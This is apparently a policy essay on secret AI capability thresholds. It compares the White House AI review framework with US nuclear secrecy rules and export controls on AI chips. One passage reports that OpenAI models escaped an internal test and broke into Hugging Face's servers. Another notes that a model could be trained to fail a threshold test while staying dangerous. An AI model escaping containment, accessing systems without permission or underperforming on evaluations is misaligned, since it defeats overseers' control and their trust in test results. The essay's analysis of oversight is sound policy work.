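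Secrecy may also help the largest companies. They could comment on the draft and plan their releases around the final version, while smaller developers had to guess what it required. Smaller labs objected soon after the August meeting, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Some people in the industry told Semafor that companies might stay out of the scheme because they didn't know enough about it. The disadvantage could be modest for a company whose models are open or too weak to be covered, but such a company might still lose business if competitors became trusted partners and it had no way to apply.

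Another problem is that the NSA may both set the threshold and judge whether a model has reached it. The agency probably knows more than any other about what makes a cyberattack dangerous, but it also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it might want early access to a model for reasons other than public safety. The order requires the NSA's director to consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration. The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, which would be one safeguard.

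Many critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose a licence without a statute authorising it. Yet in *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made a similar complaint to Semafor. On this view, other developers saw from Anthropic's experience what could happen if they displeased the government. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

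That sequence is good evidence of informal pressure, but it came before the framework existed. No company is publicly known to have declined a review under the finished framework, or to have suffered for declining. However, a company that gave in to a private threat might not tell anyone. Publishing the framework would let developers see whether a demand was part of the voluntary scheme.

The senators objected that customers may switch to Chinese models if they think Washington may suddenly restrict an American model under rules they can't read. The framework reportedly doesn't restrict open models after release, and many leading Chinese models are open. A government keen on American competitiveness might take this objection more seriously.

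Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the government's review covers the right dangers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators like these can't tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure. If officials mostly examine models that are nearly ready for release, as Axios reported, their review would come too late to prevent an escape during earlier testing.

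### How much the security reasons could cover

Some of this material should probably stay secret, but the security reasons do not justify withholding all of it.

| Material | Could publication help an attacker? | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Yes, especially if they use unknown flaws | The number of tests and the skills they measure |
| Cut-off | Hardly, though a developer might aim just below it | The date officials set it and any later changes; the cut-off itself once they retire the test |
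| Definition of a covered model, and steps in the review | No | The full text |
| Security during the review | Yes, if it gives locations or technical settings | The general standard of protection |
| Trusted partners | Perhaps, until the model's general release | The selection criteria and the number of partners; names later, if the companies agree |
| Legal authority, responsible officials and appeals | No | Everything except privileged legal advice |
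| CAISI's capability reports | Perhaps, if they show how to carry out an attack | Overall results, and more detail for models that anyone can download |

Most of the framework is probably safe to publish. The order called for it to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and the choice of partners. A few technical details may need redaction, but the government has not publicly explained how the procedure itself could help an attacker.

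The threshold is harder to open to public scrutiny. The government could publish the whole framework without revealing the NSA's tests or its cut-off, but the public still couldn't tell whether the agency had set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally. Someone outside the agency would need a clearance to check that.

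## Nuclear secrecy as a precedent

The United States has kept nuclear secrets since the Second World War under two sets of rules. One covers knowledge that could help someone build a bomb, and the other covers the security of civilian power plants, which must meet a government standard that the public can read only in part. The plant standard is the closer match for a classified AI threshold, but the weapons rules show what happens when a government treats a whole field of knowledge as secret.

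### Born secret

Most classified information becomes secret because an official decides it should, and officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed the default for nuclear knowledge by creating a category called Restricted Data, which is secret unless the government decides to release it. Under the current law, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. The government has released most knowledge about power reactors.

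Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret". On the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, even a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own, without ever seeing a government document, may not share it. Restricted Data also has no expiry date, whereas most other classified records lose their protection after 25 years unless an agency claims an exemption.

The Act is too broad for an official to determine from it whether a particular sentence is secret, so the Department of Energy writes classification guides, which divide a subject into small statements and specify whether each is classified. For instance, the department allows anyone to say that 4 kilograms of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive. An AI company could write a similar guide for its test reports, and its reviewers would then have less reason to black out whole pages. But readers can learn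 from a guide which facts matter most, so the department keeps many of its guides secret too.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, wrote an article about how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He had pieced the design together from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons factories, without access to classified documents. He wanted to show that secrecy about bombs kept citizens out of the debate about building them.

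When the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the draft, the department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data. The government then sued to stop publication (*United States v. The Progressive*). It argued that even if the separate facts were public, Morland had produced a secret by combining them.

Judge Robert Warren blocked the article's publication in March 1979. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, while wrongly letting it publish might help cause a nuclear war. His choice is understandable, but a judge who reasons this way will side with secrecy whenever the government describes a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely.

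The secret lasted about six more months. A researcher helping the defence found a hydrogen bomb report on the open library shelves at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, and officials said they had declassified it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can own an idea that a private citizen worked out alone.

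The lawsuit also drew attention to the article, as the attempted ban did for *Spycatcher*. An AI company or agency that goes to court over a leaked list of dangerous routes would risk publicizing the list in the same way. Many more people could also do what Morland did, because a capable AI model can gather scattered facts much faster than he could.

### What secrecy cost, and what it failed to stop

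*Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, begins with physicists who tried to keep their own findings secret before any law required it. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to withhold results that pointed towards a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, an example of the unilateralist's curse. American physicists later withheld their papers on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded that other countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

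The US government also used publication to keep secrets. Days after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it released a long technical account, the Smyth Report, which explained the basic physics and left out most of the engineering. Wellerstein points out that this set a boundary for scientists, who could discuss what was in the report but had to stay silent about the rest. A published capability threshold with a withheld annex could give an AI company's staff similar guidance.

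Officials sometimes kept information secret for worse reasons. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, wrote that documents about experiments on human beings should be secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Few people could challenge that decision because few knew the documents existed.

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb while working on the Manhattan Project. The Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. For several years, the Soviet government knew much more about the design than American voters or most members of Congress did.

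The secrecy may still have slowed down countries that had no spy like Klaus Fuchs, though nobody can measure by how much. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are also very hard to make, so even a country with a perfect design needs years of industrial work, whereas someone who obtains a working cyberattack needs little more than a computer. This difference is a reason for more secrecy about AI, at least about the dangerous details.

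### A threshold in kilograms

Even in this field, some thresholds are public. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a measure called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, the figure is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material unavoidably lost during manufacture.

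Inspectors plan their work around these numbers. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium within about a month if it has already been separated from spent fuel, and within about three months if a bomb-maker would still have to extract it. Weighing civilian material is much easier to do openly than checking a warhead whose design the inspectors aren't allowed to learn.

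The IAEA's plutonium figure, 8 kilograms, is public, so anyone can compare it with other figures and question it. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the Department of Energy's declassified figure is 4. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its figure to 1 kilogram. The IAEA has not changed it, and may have good reason, since a lower figure would mean more frequent and expensive inspections.

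The IAEA publishes its threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, even though a government that wants to cheat could aim just below it. The same risk is the usual objection to publishing an AI cut-off. Countries would probably not have accepted inspections based on a number they couldn't see.

American regulations also publish some quantities. *Purpose and scope*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies security rules to air shipments of more than 20 grams of plutonium, or smaller amounts if the plutonium is especially radioactive. The same regulation describes the attack that a nuclear plant must be able to repel, but gives almost no numbers for it.

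### The attack a plant must repel

Private guards protect American nuclear plants, but they aren't expected to defeat an army. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, therefore defines a "design basis threat", the attack that each plant has to be ready for. Anything larger is mainly the government's responsibility. The NRC wrote the first version in 1977. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, after the bombing of the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a plant, and raised the standard again after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

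| Feature of the attack | What the regulation publishes | What the NRC withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Well trained, willing to kill or be killed, in one group or several | How many |
| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy | The exact weapons and ammunition |
| Equipment | Explosives and incapacitating agents | How much each attacker can carry |
| Vehicle bombs | By land or water, possibly combined with an assault | The size of the bomb |

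The regulation also covers an employee who helps attackers by passing on information or joining in the violence. It describes hacking only as "A cyber attack".

The NRC puts the missing details in separate documents, which contain classified material and "safeguards information". GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) explains that safeguards information is sensitive because it identifies a plant's security measures, but it is not classified or Restricted Data. People need approval and a specific reason to see it. A similar middle category could suit AI companies, which create and hold most of the dangerous details about their own models.

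The figures are useful to an attacker because a terrorist group that knew how many intruders the guards were prepared for could send more. Knowing an AI cut-off gives a criminal no comparable advantage, because they don't have to defeat it to misuse the model.

The NRC has tested for itself whether plants meet the hidden standard, by sending teams to stage mock attacks with the number of attackers and the weapons that the standard allows. At one plant, GAO saw the mock attackers get into the protected area in all three exercises. The plant's owner told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the NRC then judged the plant's defence adequate. So inspectors can enforce a secret threshold if they know what it is and can order repairs.

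Details of these exercises can leak. Before one of them, a plant employee on a safety tour made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to phase out agency-led exercises by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will then run the exercises while the NRC observes, which gives the companies more control over how hard they are.

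### Commenting on a hidden standard

The NRC first raised the standard after 2001 by sending the plants non-public orders. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued because the NRC had changed a rule without the usual public procedure. The case ended when the NRC agreed to follow that procedure. In 2005 Congress also told the NRC to revise the rule and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks and threats from the air.

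The public sent 919 comments on the proposed text. Some critics called the process a secret rulemaking, because the NRC could change the details later without telling anyone. The NRC replied in *Design Basis Threat* (2007) that the published rule contained everything the plants legally had to do, and that the withheld documents were only guidance on how to do it. It added that people could comment on the number of attackers or the size of bombs without knowing the figures, and that many had.

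In public comments, several people argued that plants should prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part in the 2001 attacks. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that one government report had counted four separate hijackings, though the FBI had treated them as a single act by four teams. It said it had chosen its own number through a statistical analysis. The commenters couldn't check that analysis or find out how far the NRC's number was from 19.

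Comments were more useful on the published text. The draft rule described attackers "capable of operating as one or more teams". Critics noticed that a plant might read the "or" as permission to prepare for only one team. The NRC didn't fully accept that the phrase was ambiguous, but it rewrote the rule to require defences against both single and multiple groups. If the phrase had been in a withheld document, a plant might have used the loophole for years.

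The mock attacks cast doubt on the NRC's claim that the details were only guidance, because a plant that prepared for fewer attackers than the hidden number would risk failing its inspection. The law also bars the NRC from considering cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, and the NRC said it had not done so. But it acknowledged that the relative cost of different ways to comply might play a part in the withheld details, so cost could influence the part of the standard that outsiders couldn't read.

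The NRC showed drafts of the withheld documents to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and to New Jersey and Illinois, because all three had clearance and a need to know. It said it took no private comments on the rule from any of them. The industry was also unhappy, because it wanted the details formally incorporated into the rule so that the NRC would have to consult before changing them. The NRC refused, partly because it might then have had to disclose the details.

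### What the courts would check

The final rule of 2007 did not require plants to defend against attacks from the air. Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace sued again, and New York State brought its own challenge. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Two of the three judges on the panel accepted that private guards can't shoot down an airliner and that the NRC could rely on other agencies to protect the airspace. They also let the NRC reject "beamhenge", a proposed shield of steel beams and netting around each plant.

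All three judges agreed that the NRC could base its rule on information it had withheld, because Congress had authorised it to keep safeguards information secret. But Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on air attacks. Several public studies suggested that a plane crash could cause severe damage, perhaps even a meltdown. The NRC did not discuss these studies and relied on its own unpublished ones, which it said had confirmed that the risk was low. It hadn't offered its studies to the judges even for private review, so Thomas wrote that the court had to accept their contents "on faith".

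Mothers for Peace did better at first in a separate case about spent fuel at Diablo Canyon, a plant in California. In 2006 the court ruled that the NRC could not simply refuse to consider terrorism in its environmental review of the fuel store. The NRC then reviewed the risk and concluded that even a severe attack would probably expose the nearest resident to well under 5 rem, the yearly limit for American radiation workers. The group suspected that the NRC had left out attacks that set the fuel on fire, and asked for a closed hearing to examine the evidence.

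The Ninth Circuit ruled in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011) that the group had no right to a closed hearing, even if its lawyer and expert held the necessary security clearances. The court accepted the NRC staff's assurance to the commissioners that they knew about the fire scenario and that it didn't change their conclusion. Judge Thomas, who had dissented in 2009, wrote the opinion. The NRC had, however, ordered its staff to give the group a list of the documents they had relied on, with the legal grounds for withholding them.

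In both cases, the judges examined whether the NRC had followed the law and given a plausible explanation, but they didn't test the hidden evidence. Someone who sues over a classified AI threshold will probably get the same limited review unless Congress gives them a right to a closed hearing or tells judges to inspect the evidence.

### How industry objections changed the standard

GAO, the congressional watchdog that audited the chemical plant rankings, saw much more than the courts did. It compared a January draft of the 2003 standard with the recommendations NRC staff made in April and the version the commissioners approved. It also read the industry's letters and the commissioners' votes. Even so, one agency refused to show GAO passages that the agency had classified.

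GAO found the process "generally logical and well defined". The NRC's threat analysts studied past terrorist attacks and recommended an attacking force within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and the commissioners kept that size. But several other parts of the standard became weaker after NEI objected to them.

| Part of the draft | NEI's objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Bombs of that size were unlikely, and some plants lacked the land to keep one far enough away | Staff cut the bomb to the size NEI had proposed |
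| Weapons | One would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost up to $7 million per site at first | Staff removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
| Violent insider | Up to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Staff kept the insider, but the commissioners let plants reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring employees |

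NRC officials told GAO that these changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what plants could reasonably do, not from the industry's objections. The staff did have some reasons of their own, such as the fact that terrorists had rarely used vehicle bombs as large as the one in the draft. But GAO concluded that the staff had made changes the industry recommended "even though the intelligence information had not changed".

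The commissioners' decision to remove the other two weapons is harder to explain. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in the memorandum recording their decision. In their written votes, one argued that only an enemy state would use such weapons, and another asked whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. The Department of Energy, which protects similar material at its own sites, included several weapons that the NRC left out.

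GAO recommended that a different office handle the industry's comments, so that threat analysts could work without pressure. It also recommended that the commissioners write down how they decide what private guards can reasonably be expected to handle. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It said it had consulted the industry during the analysis only because it was in a hurry after the 2001 attacks, and had since returned to finishing its proposals before consulting. It denied that its decisions were arbitrary and warned that detailed criteria could unduly restrict its judgement.

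In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, the head of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said the audit showed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. GAO itself wrote only of the appearance and possibility of such influence. I think the evidence supports something in between. The bomb ended up at exactly the size the industry wanted, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a company can also persuade a regulator on the merits. Without written criteria, even an auditor with access to the files couldn't tell which had happened.

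The public learned of these changes three years after the NRC made them. The public can respond much sooner when the rules are published. In June 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting its security regulations, with the stated aim of making them more efficient (*Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists objected on the day the proposal appeared, arguing that its real purpose was to save plant owners money (*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, 2026). The group may be wrong, but the NRC has to answer its objection before the rule becomes final.

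### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When Congress invented Restricted Data, the government had built almost everything in the nuclear field and employed most of the people who understood it, whereas private companies built today's leading AI models and their staff wrote many of the tests. Nuclear secrecy was awkward to apply even to one such company. Around 1970, a Michigan firm called KMS began to design fuel pellets for laser fusion, which uses some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. According to Wellerstein, the Atomic Energy Commission treated the work as Restricted Data and made the firm reach an agreement with it before going ahead. Doing this for every AI developer would be much harder, and impossible for those abroad. It would also revive the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open.

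Nuclear facts also change slowly. The IAEA has used 8 kilograms for plutonium since the 1970s, and the NRC made only two major revisions to its plant standard in the first thirty years. AI tests can become too easy within a single generation of models, as Google's 12 hard hacking challenges did. The NRC keeps details in a separate document that it can update without a new rule. Doing the same would help an AI regulator keep up, but it would also let the regulator loosen a hidden cut-off overnight. The regulator could reduce that problem, without helping an attacker, by announcing the date of each change and whether it made the standard stricter or weaker.

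The NRC also has power over the plants. An owner needs a licence, must submit a security plan for approval, and has to fix any weakness that inspectors find. Review under Executive Order 14409 is officially voluntary, so a secret AI threshold may be harder to enforce than the nuclear one. It may also be harder to see, because the NRC published a general rule, answered hundreds of comments on it and let auditors read most of the file, while the White House has withheld even the parts of its AI framework that sound unclassified.

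The two cases are most alike in industry's influence. In both, companies commented on a draft that the public couldn't see. The AI developers may have improved the framework or talked officials out of requirements that would have cost them money. GAO could investigate the nuclear case because the NRC had kept its analysts' original recommendations, the industry's letters and the commissioners' written votes. An auditor of the AI threshold would need similar records, including the cut-off that officials first proposed and any reasons they gave for changing it.

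## Export controls: published limits, closed rulemaking

US export controls on AI chips are almost the opposite of the country's nuclear plant standard. Anyone can read the numbers that determine whether a chip needs an export licence, but officials choose those numbers largely in private, often put them into force before the public can comment, and decide confidentially who gets a licence. The controls are run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

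### A limit anyone can calculate

The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance. This is the number of operations the chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits the chip uses for each number). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the legal formula:

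total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because chipmakers' datasheets count each step as two operations.

Nvidia advertises its A100, a chip for training AI models, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992, which is 4% over the limit of 4,800. The A100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 is also 4,992, so Nvidia couldn't get a lower score by quoting its 8-bit speed instead. A rival or a journalist can do the same calculation. The narrow margin suggests that officials set the limit to cover an existing product.

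### How Nvidia designed around the limits

Under the first rule, issued in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached both a processing performance of 4,800 and a set rate of data exchange with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives that rate as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

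The A100's link ran at 600 GB/s. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a 400 GB/s link. It later slowed the link on its more powerful H100 and sold the result as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones when it came out in December 2024.

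A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the test. Officials had learned that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 needed one.

They also added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a restricted one. The controls now covered data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

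Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 (148 × 16) is 32 points below the first of those limits, and its density of about 2.9 is below the second.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No licence needed | No licence needed |

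The H20 can read its own memory very quickly, which matters a great deal for running a trained model, but neither rule measured this speed.

These chips are the main evidence that a company can design a product around a published limit. They are weaker evidence for keeping limits secret, since exporters have to know a limit to obey it. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so the 2023 limits did restrict processing performance, and Nvidia took advantage of what they didn't cover. The government closed the first gap by choosing better measures, which it could do in public.

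A published cut-off could cause more trouble with AI models than with chips. Slowing a chip's link to get under the limit does make the chip slower, but a model trained to fail a test may be as dangerous as before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows how a regulator can publish a number and still make it hard to game. Since January 2026, officials have considered licences for China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Before that, the default was to refuse. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so officials again seem to have set the limits to fit an existing product. But a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so manufacturers gain nothing by designing a new one to fit.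 An independent American laboratory must also choose and test a sample of each batch. An AI regulator could similarly let outsiders choose the test questions, which would make the cut-off much safer to publish.

### Rules that take effect before anyone can comment

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite and consider comments, and wait at least 30 days before the final version takes effect. But section 553(a)(1) of Title 5 exempts any "military or foreign affairs function of the United States".

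A broader exemption, in 50 U.S.C. § 4821, frees nearly everything export officials do under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from those steps, so they don't have to show that a particular rule concerns foreign affairs. The section also removes the usual right under the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an agency's decision in court. A company could still try a constitutional claim, but no chipmaker appears to have challenged the limits in court.

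An earlier export law had the same exemption, but Congress intended officials to propose rules for comment before they took effect, as far as practicable, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. An appendix to a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, still argued that exporters needed more access to the courts, and that judges could provide it without endangering security if they stayed out of foreign policy.

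Officials have issued most of the AI chip rules as interim final rules. An interim final rule has full legal force from the start, but the agency takes comments afterwards and may revise it.

| Rule | In force | Comments accepted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip limits | October 2022 | 13 October 2022 to 1 February 2023 | A clearer formula and other changes a year later |
| Wider limits | 17 November 2023 | Until 18 December 2023 | Corrections in April 2024 |
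| Worldwide licensing (the "AI Diffusion Rule") | Most duties due from 15 May 2025 | Until 15 May 2025 | Officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it |
| Case-by-case licences for China | 15 January 2026 | None | No formal reply to critics required |
| Remote access to chips | 19 November 2026 | Until 19 January 2027 | Not yet known |

The first rule took effect on 7 October 2022, six days before the comment period opened, according to the official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Comments on the AI Diffusion Rule were due on the day most of the duties were to begin, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted. Protests from industry and allied governments probably did more to stop that rule than any formal comment.

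### What the comments changed

Comments on the first rule did make a difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered 43 of them, which raised 78 topics. One commenter pointed out that the processing limit depended on counting a chip's "operations", a word the rule never defined and the industry used inconsistently. Officials agreed and worked out the current formula with a technical advisory committee, but the published limit had been inexact for its first year.

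Another commenter noticed that the rule required licences for some computer technology going to any country except Canada. Officials had not intended this and removed the requirement. Exporters also complained that they couldn't tell what a catch-all covered, so officials replaced it with nine named product categories.

Public comments mostly improved the wording. Officials revised the actual limits in extensive talks with the advisory committees, which include industry experts and hold some meetings in private. One commenter asked the government to publish the policy reasons for its chip controls, or at least share them with the committees. Officials replied that they did try to share such background with the committees, particularly in closed sessions. A company with a seat on a committee could therefore learn why a limit was chosen, while competitors without a seat saw only the number.

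Mistakes continued after the first round of comments. In October 2023 officials told one commenter that they had kept the link-speed test, but the new limits don't contain one. The following April they issued another rule to fix what they called "inadvertent errors", according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). In January 2025 they published a table that exempted the most powerful chips from a licence requirement meant for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected it 26 days later. The hidden error in the Department of Homeland Security's chemical plant rankings lasted much longer. The comparison is rough, because a misprint in a table is easier to spot than bad data in a model, and another part of the export regulations already stated the licence requirement correctly.

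Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In October 2023, officials wrote that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres outside China, and asked for comments on further rules. Companies could get around the ban on physical sales by using chips remotely until the government closed the loophole in November 2026 (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

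The public text has also left people unsure what the law was. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after officials said they wouldn't enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says this made it unclear which parts were still valid, since some repeated older guidance. On 31 May 2026 officials confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

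### The newest limit

The November rule applies to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would score about 32 million, so a cluster a little over a third of that size would reach the threshold.

The government counts linked data centres together to stop operators from staying under the threshold by dividing their chips between sites. Morrison Foerster still advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves these customers. The firm also calls some of the government's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

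It is unclear who chose the 12 million figure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The government now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) Neither body normally writes the technical limits for chips. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau invites comments on the rule, though it says others wrote it.

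### Letters to a single company

Officials can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a product the published limits don't cover. Exporters call these "is informed" letters. Nvidia has received at least three.

The first letter, dated 26 August 2022, restricted sales of the A100 and H100 to China six weeks before the first chip rule. The second came on 23 October 2023. The new rule gave exporters until 17 November to prepare, but the letter applied the controls to Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips immediately. In April 2025 a third letter required a licence for the H20 and for any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the published limits, which did not change.

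The public learned of these letters because Nvidia is publicly traded and must tell investors about events that could seriously affect its business. A private company might not have disclosed them. Pozen's distinction between shallow and deep secrets applies here, since most people know such letters exist but can't know how many there are or whom they bind.

A letter can close a gap quickly, and the H20 letter had a reasonable technical basis. But such letters also let officials make exceptions in private. In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. The payment doesn't make the chip less useful to a foreign army, so either the risk was smaller than officials implied in the April letter or they decided to accept it for other reasons.

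The June order to Anthropic also went to a single company, and officials might enforce an AI capability threshold the same way. If they did, they could publish the general criterion within a few days, so that rivals could check whether it applied to them too. After the first Nvidia letter, officials published the general criterion within weeks.

### Who gets a licence

A company can tell from a published limit when it has to ask for permission to export, but not whether permission will be granted. Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications alongside Commerce. Those three departments normally have 30 days to recommend a decision. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee chaired by Commerce, and a department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president.

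Outsiders see very little of the licensing process. The law requires officials to keep licensing information confidential unless they decide that releasing it is in the national interest, though certain congressional committees can ask for it. One commenter on the 2022 rule wanted statistics on pending, refused and returned applications, and on licences with restrictive conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the law restricted what it could disclose, and promised only that any data it released would be accurate.

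Under the January 2026 rule, a company may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. This limit is public, but the company reports its American sales in a confidential application, so outsiders can't tell whether it has exceeded the limit.

Companies have a fair claim to some of this secrecy, because applications name their customers and describe their products. The government could still publish totals, such as the number of chips approved for each country, after a delay long enough to protect individual deals. Congress took a small step toward this with a 2025 law that requires annual reports to its committees on licences for certain restricted foreign companies. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China.

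### Which reasons carry over to AI

The best reason for closed rulemaking is that buyers will stockpile a product if they know a ban is coming. Officials argued that if they had delayed the 2022 rule by six months, Chinese companies would have used the time to buy chipmaking machines and hoard parts for supercomputers. This seems right, and something similar could happen with AI models. If a government announced that it would soon restrict models above a certain threshold, a developer might rush to release one before the deadline, and if people could download it, the government could not retrieve the copies later.

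But the threat of stockpiling ends when the rule takes effect. That threat can justify drafting an AI threshold in private, but it can't explain why the White House has kept its framework for reviewing AI models secret since August.

Diplomacy may justify longer secrecy. Chip controls work better if other countries that make the same equipment adopt them too, and their governments may not want to negotiate in public. The Bureau of Industry and Security said discussions with allies helped shape the 2023 rule. The same reason would apply if several governments were negotiating a common AI threshold, but it has little to do with how an American agency reviews an American model before its release at home.

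Private rulemaking also favours companies that can reach the people in charge. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump for access to the Chinese market, and Trump announced in December 2025 that the company could sell its H200 chip there. The rule allowing the sales came out a month later, with no comment period before or after. The official reason, which may be right, was that the change would support American leadership in AI. But people who thought the sales were dangerous had no formal chance to say why, and officials had no duty to answer them. The AI developers that commented on the White House's draft framework had a similar advantage.

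An AI regulator that has to act quickly could use an interim final rule. The regulator would put the threshold into force at once, publish the definition the same day, and answer comments afterwards, while keeping hazardous test items secret. Developers would get equal notice, and outsiders could check the definition for mistakes. The regulator should also set a date for the revised version, because export officials took a year to define an "operation", and an AI developer can release several new models in that time.

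## Company redactions and the line between safety and commercial secrecy

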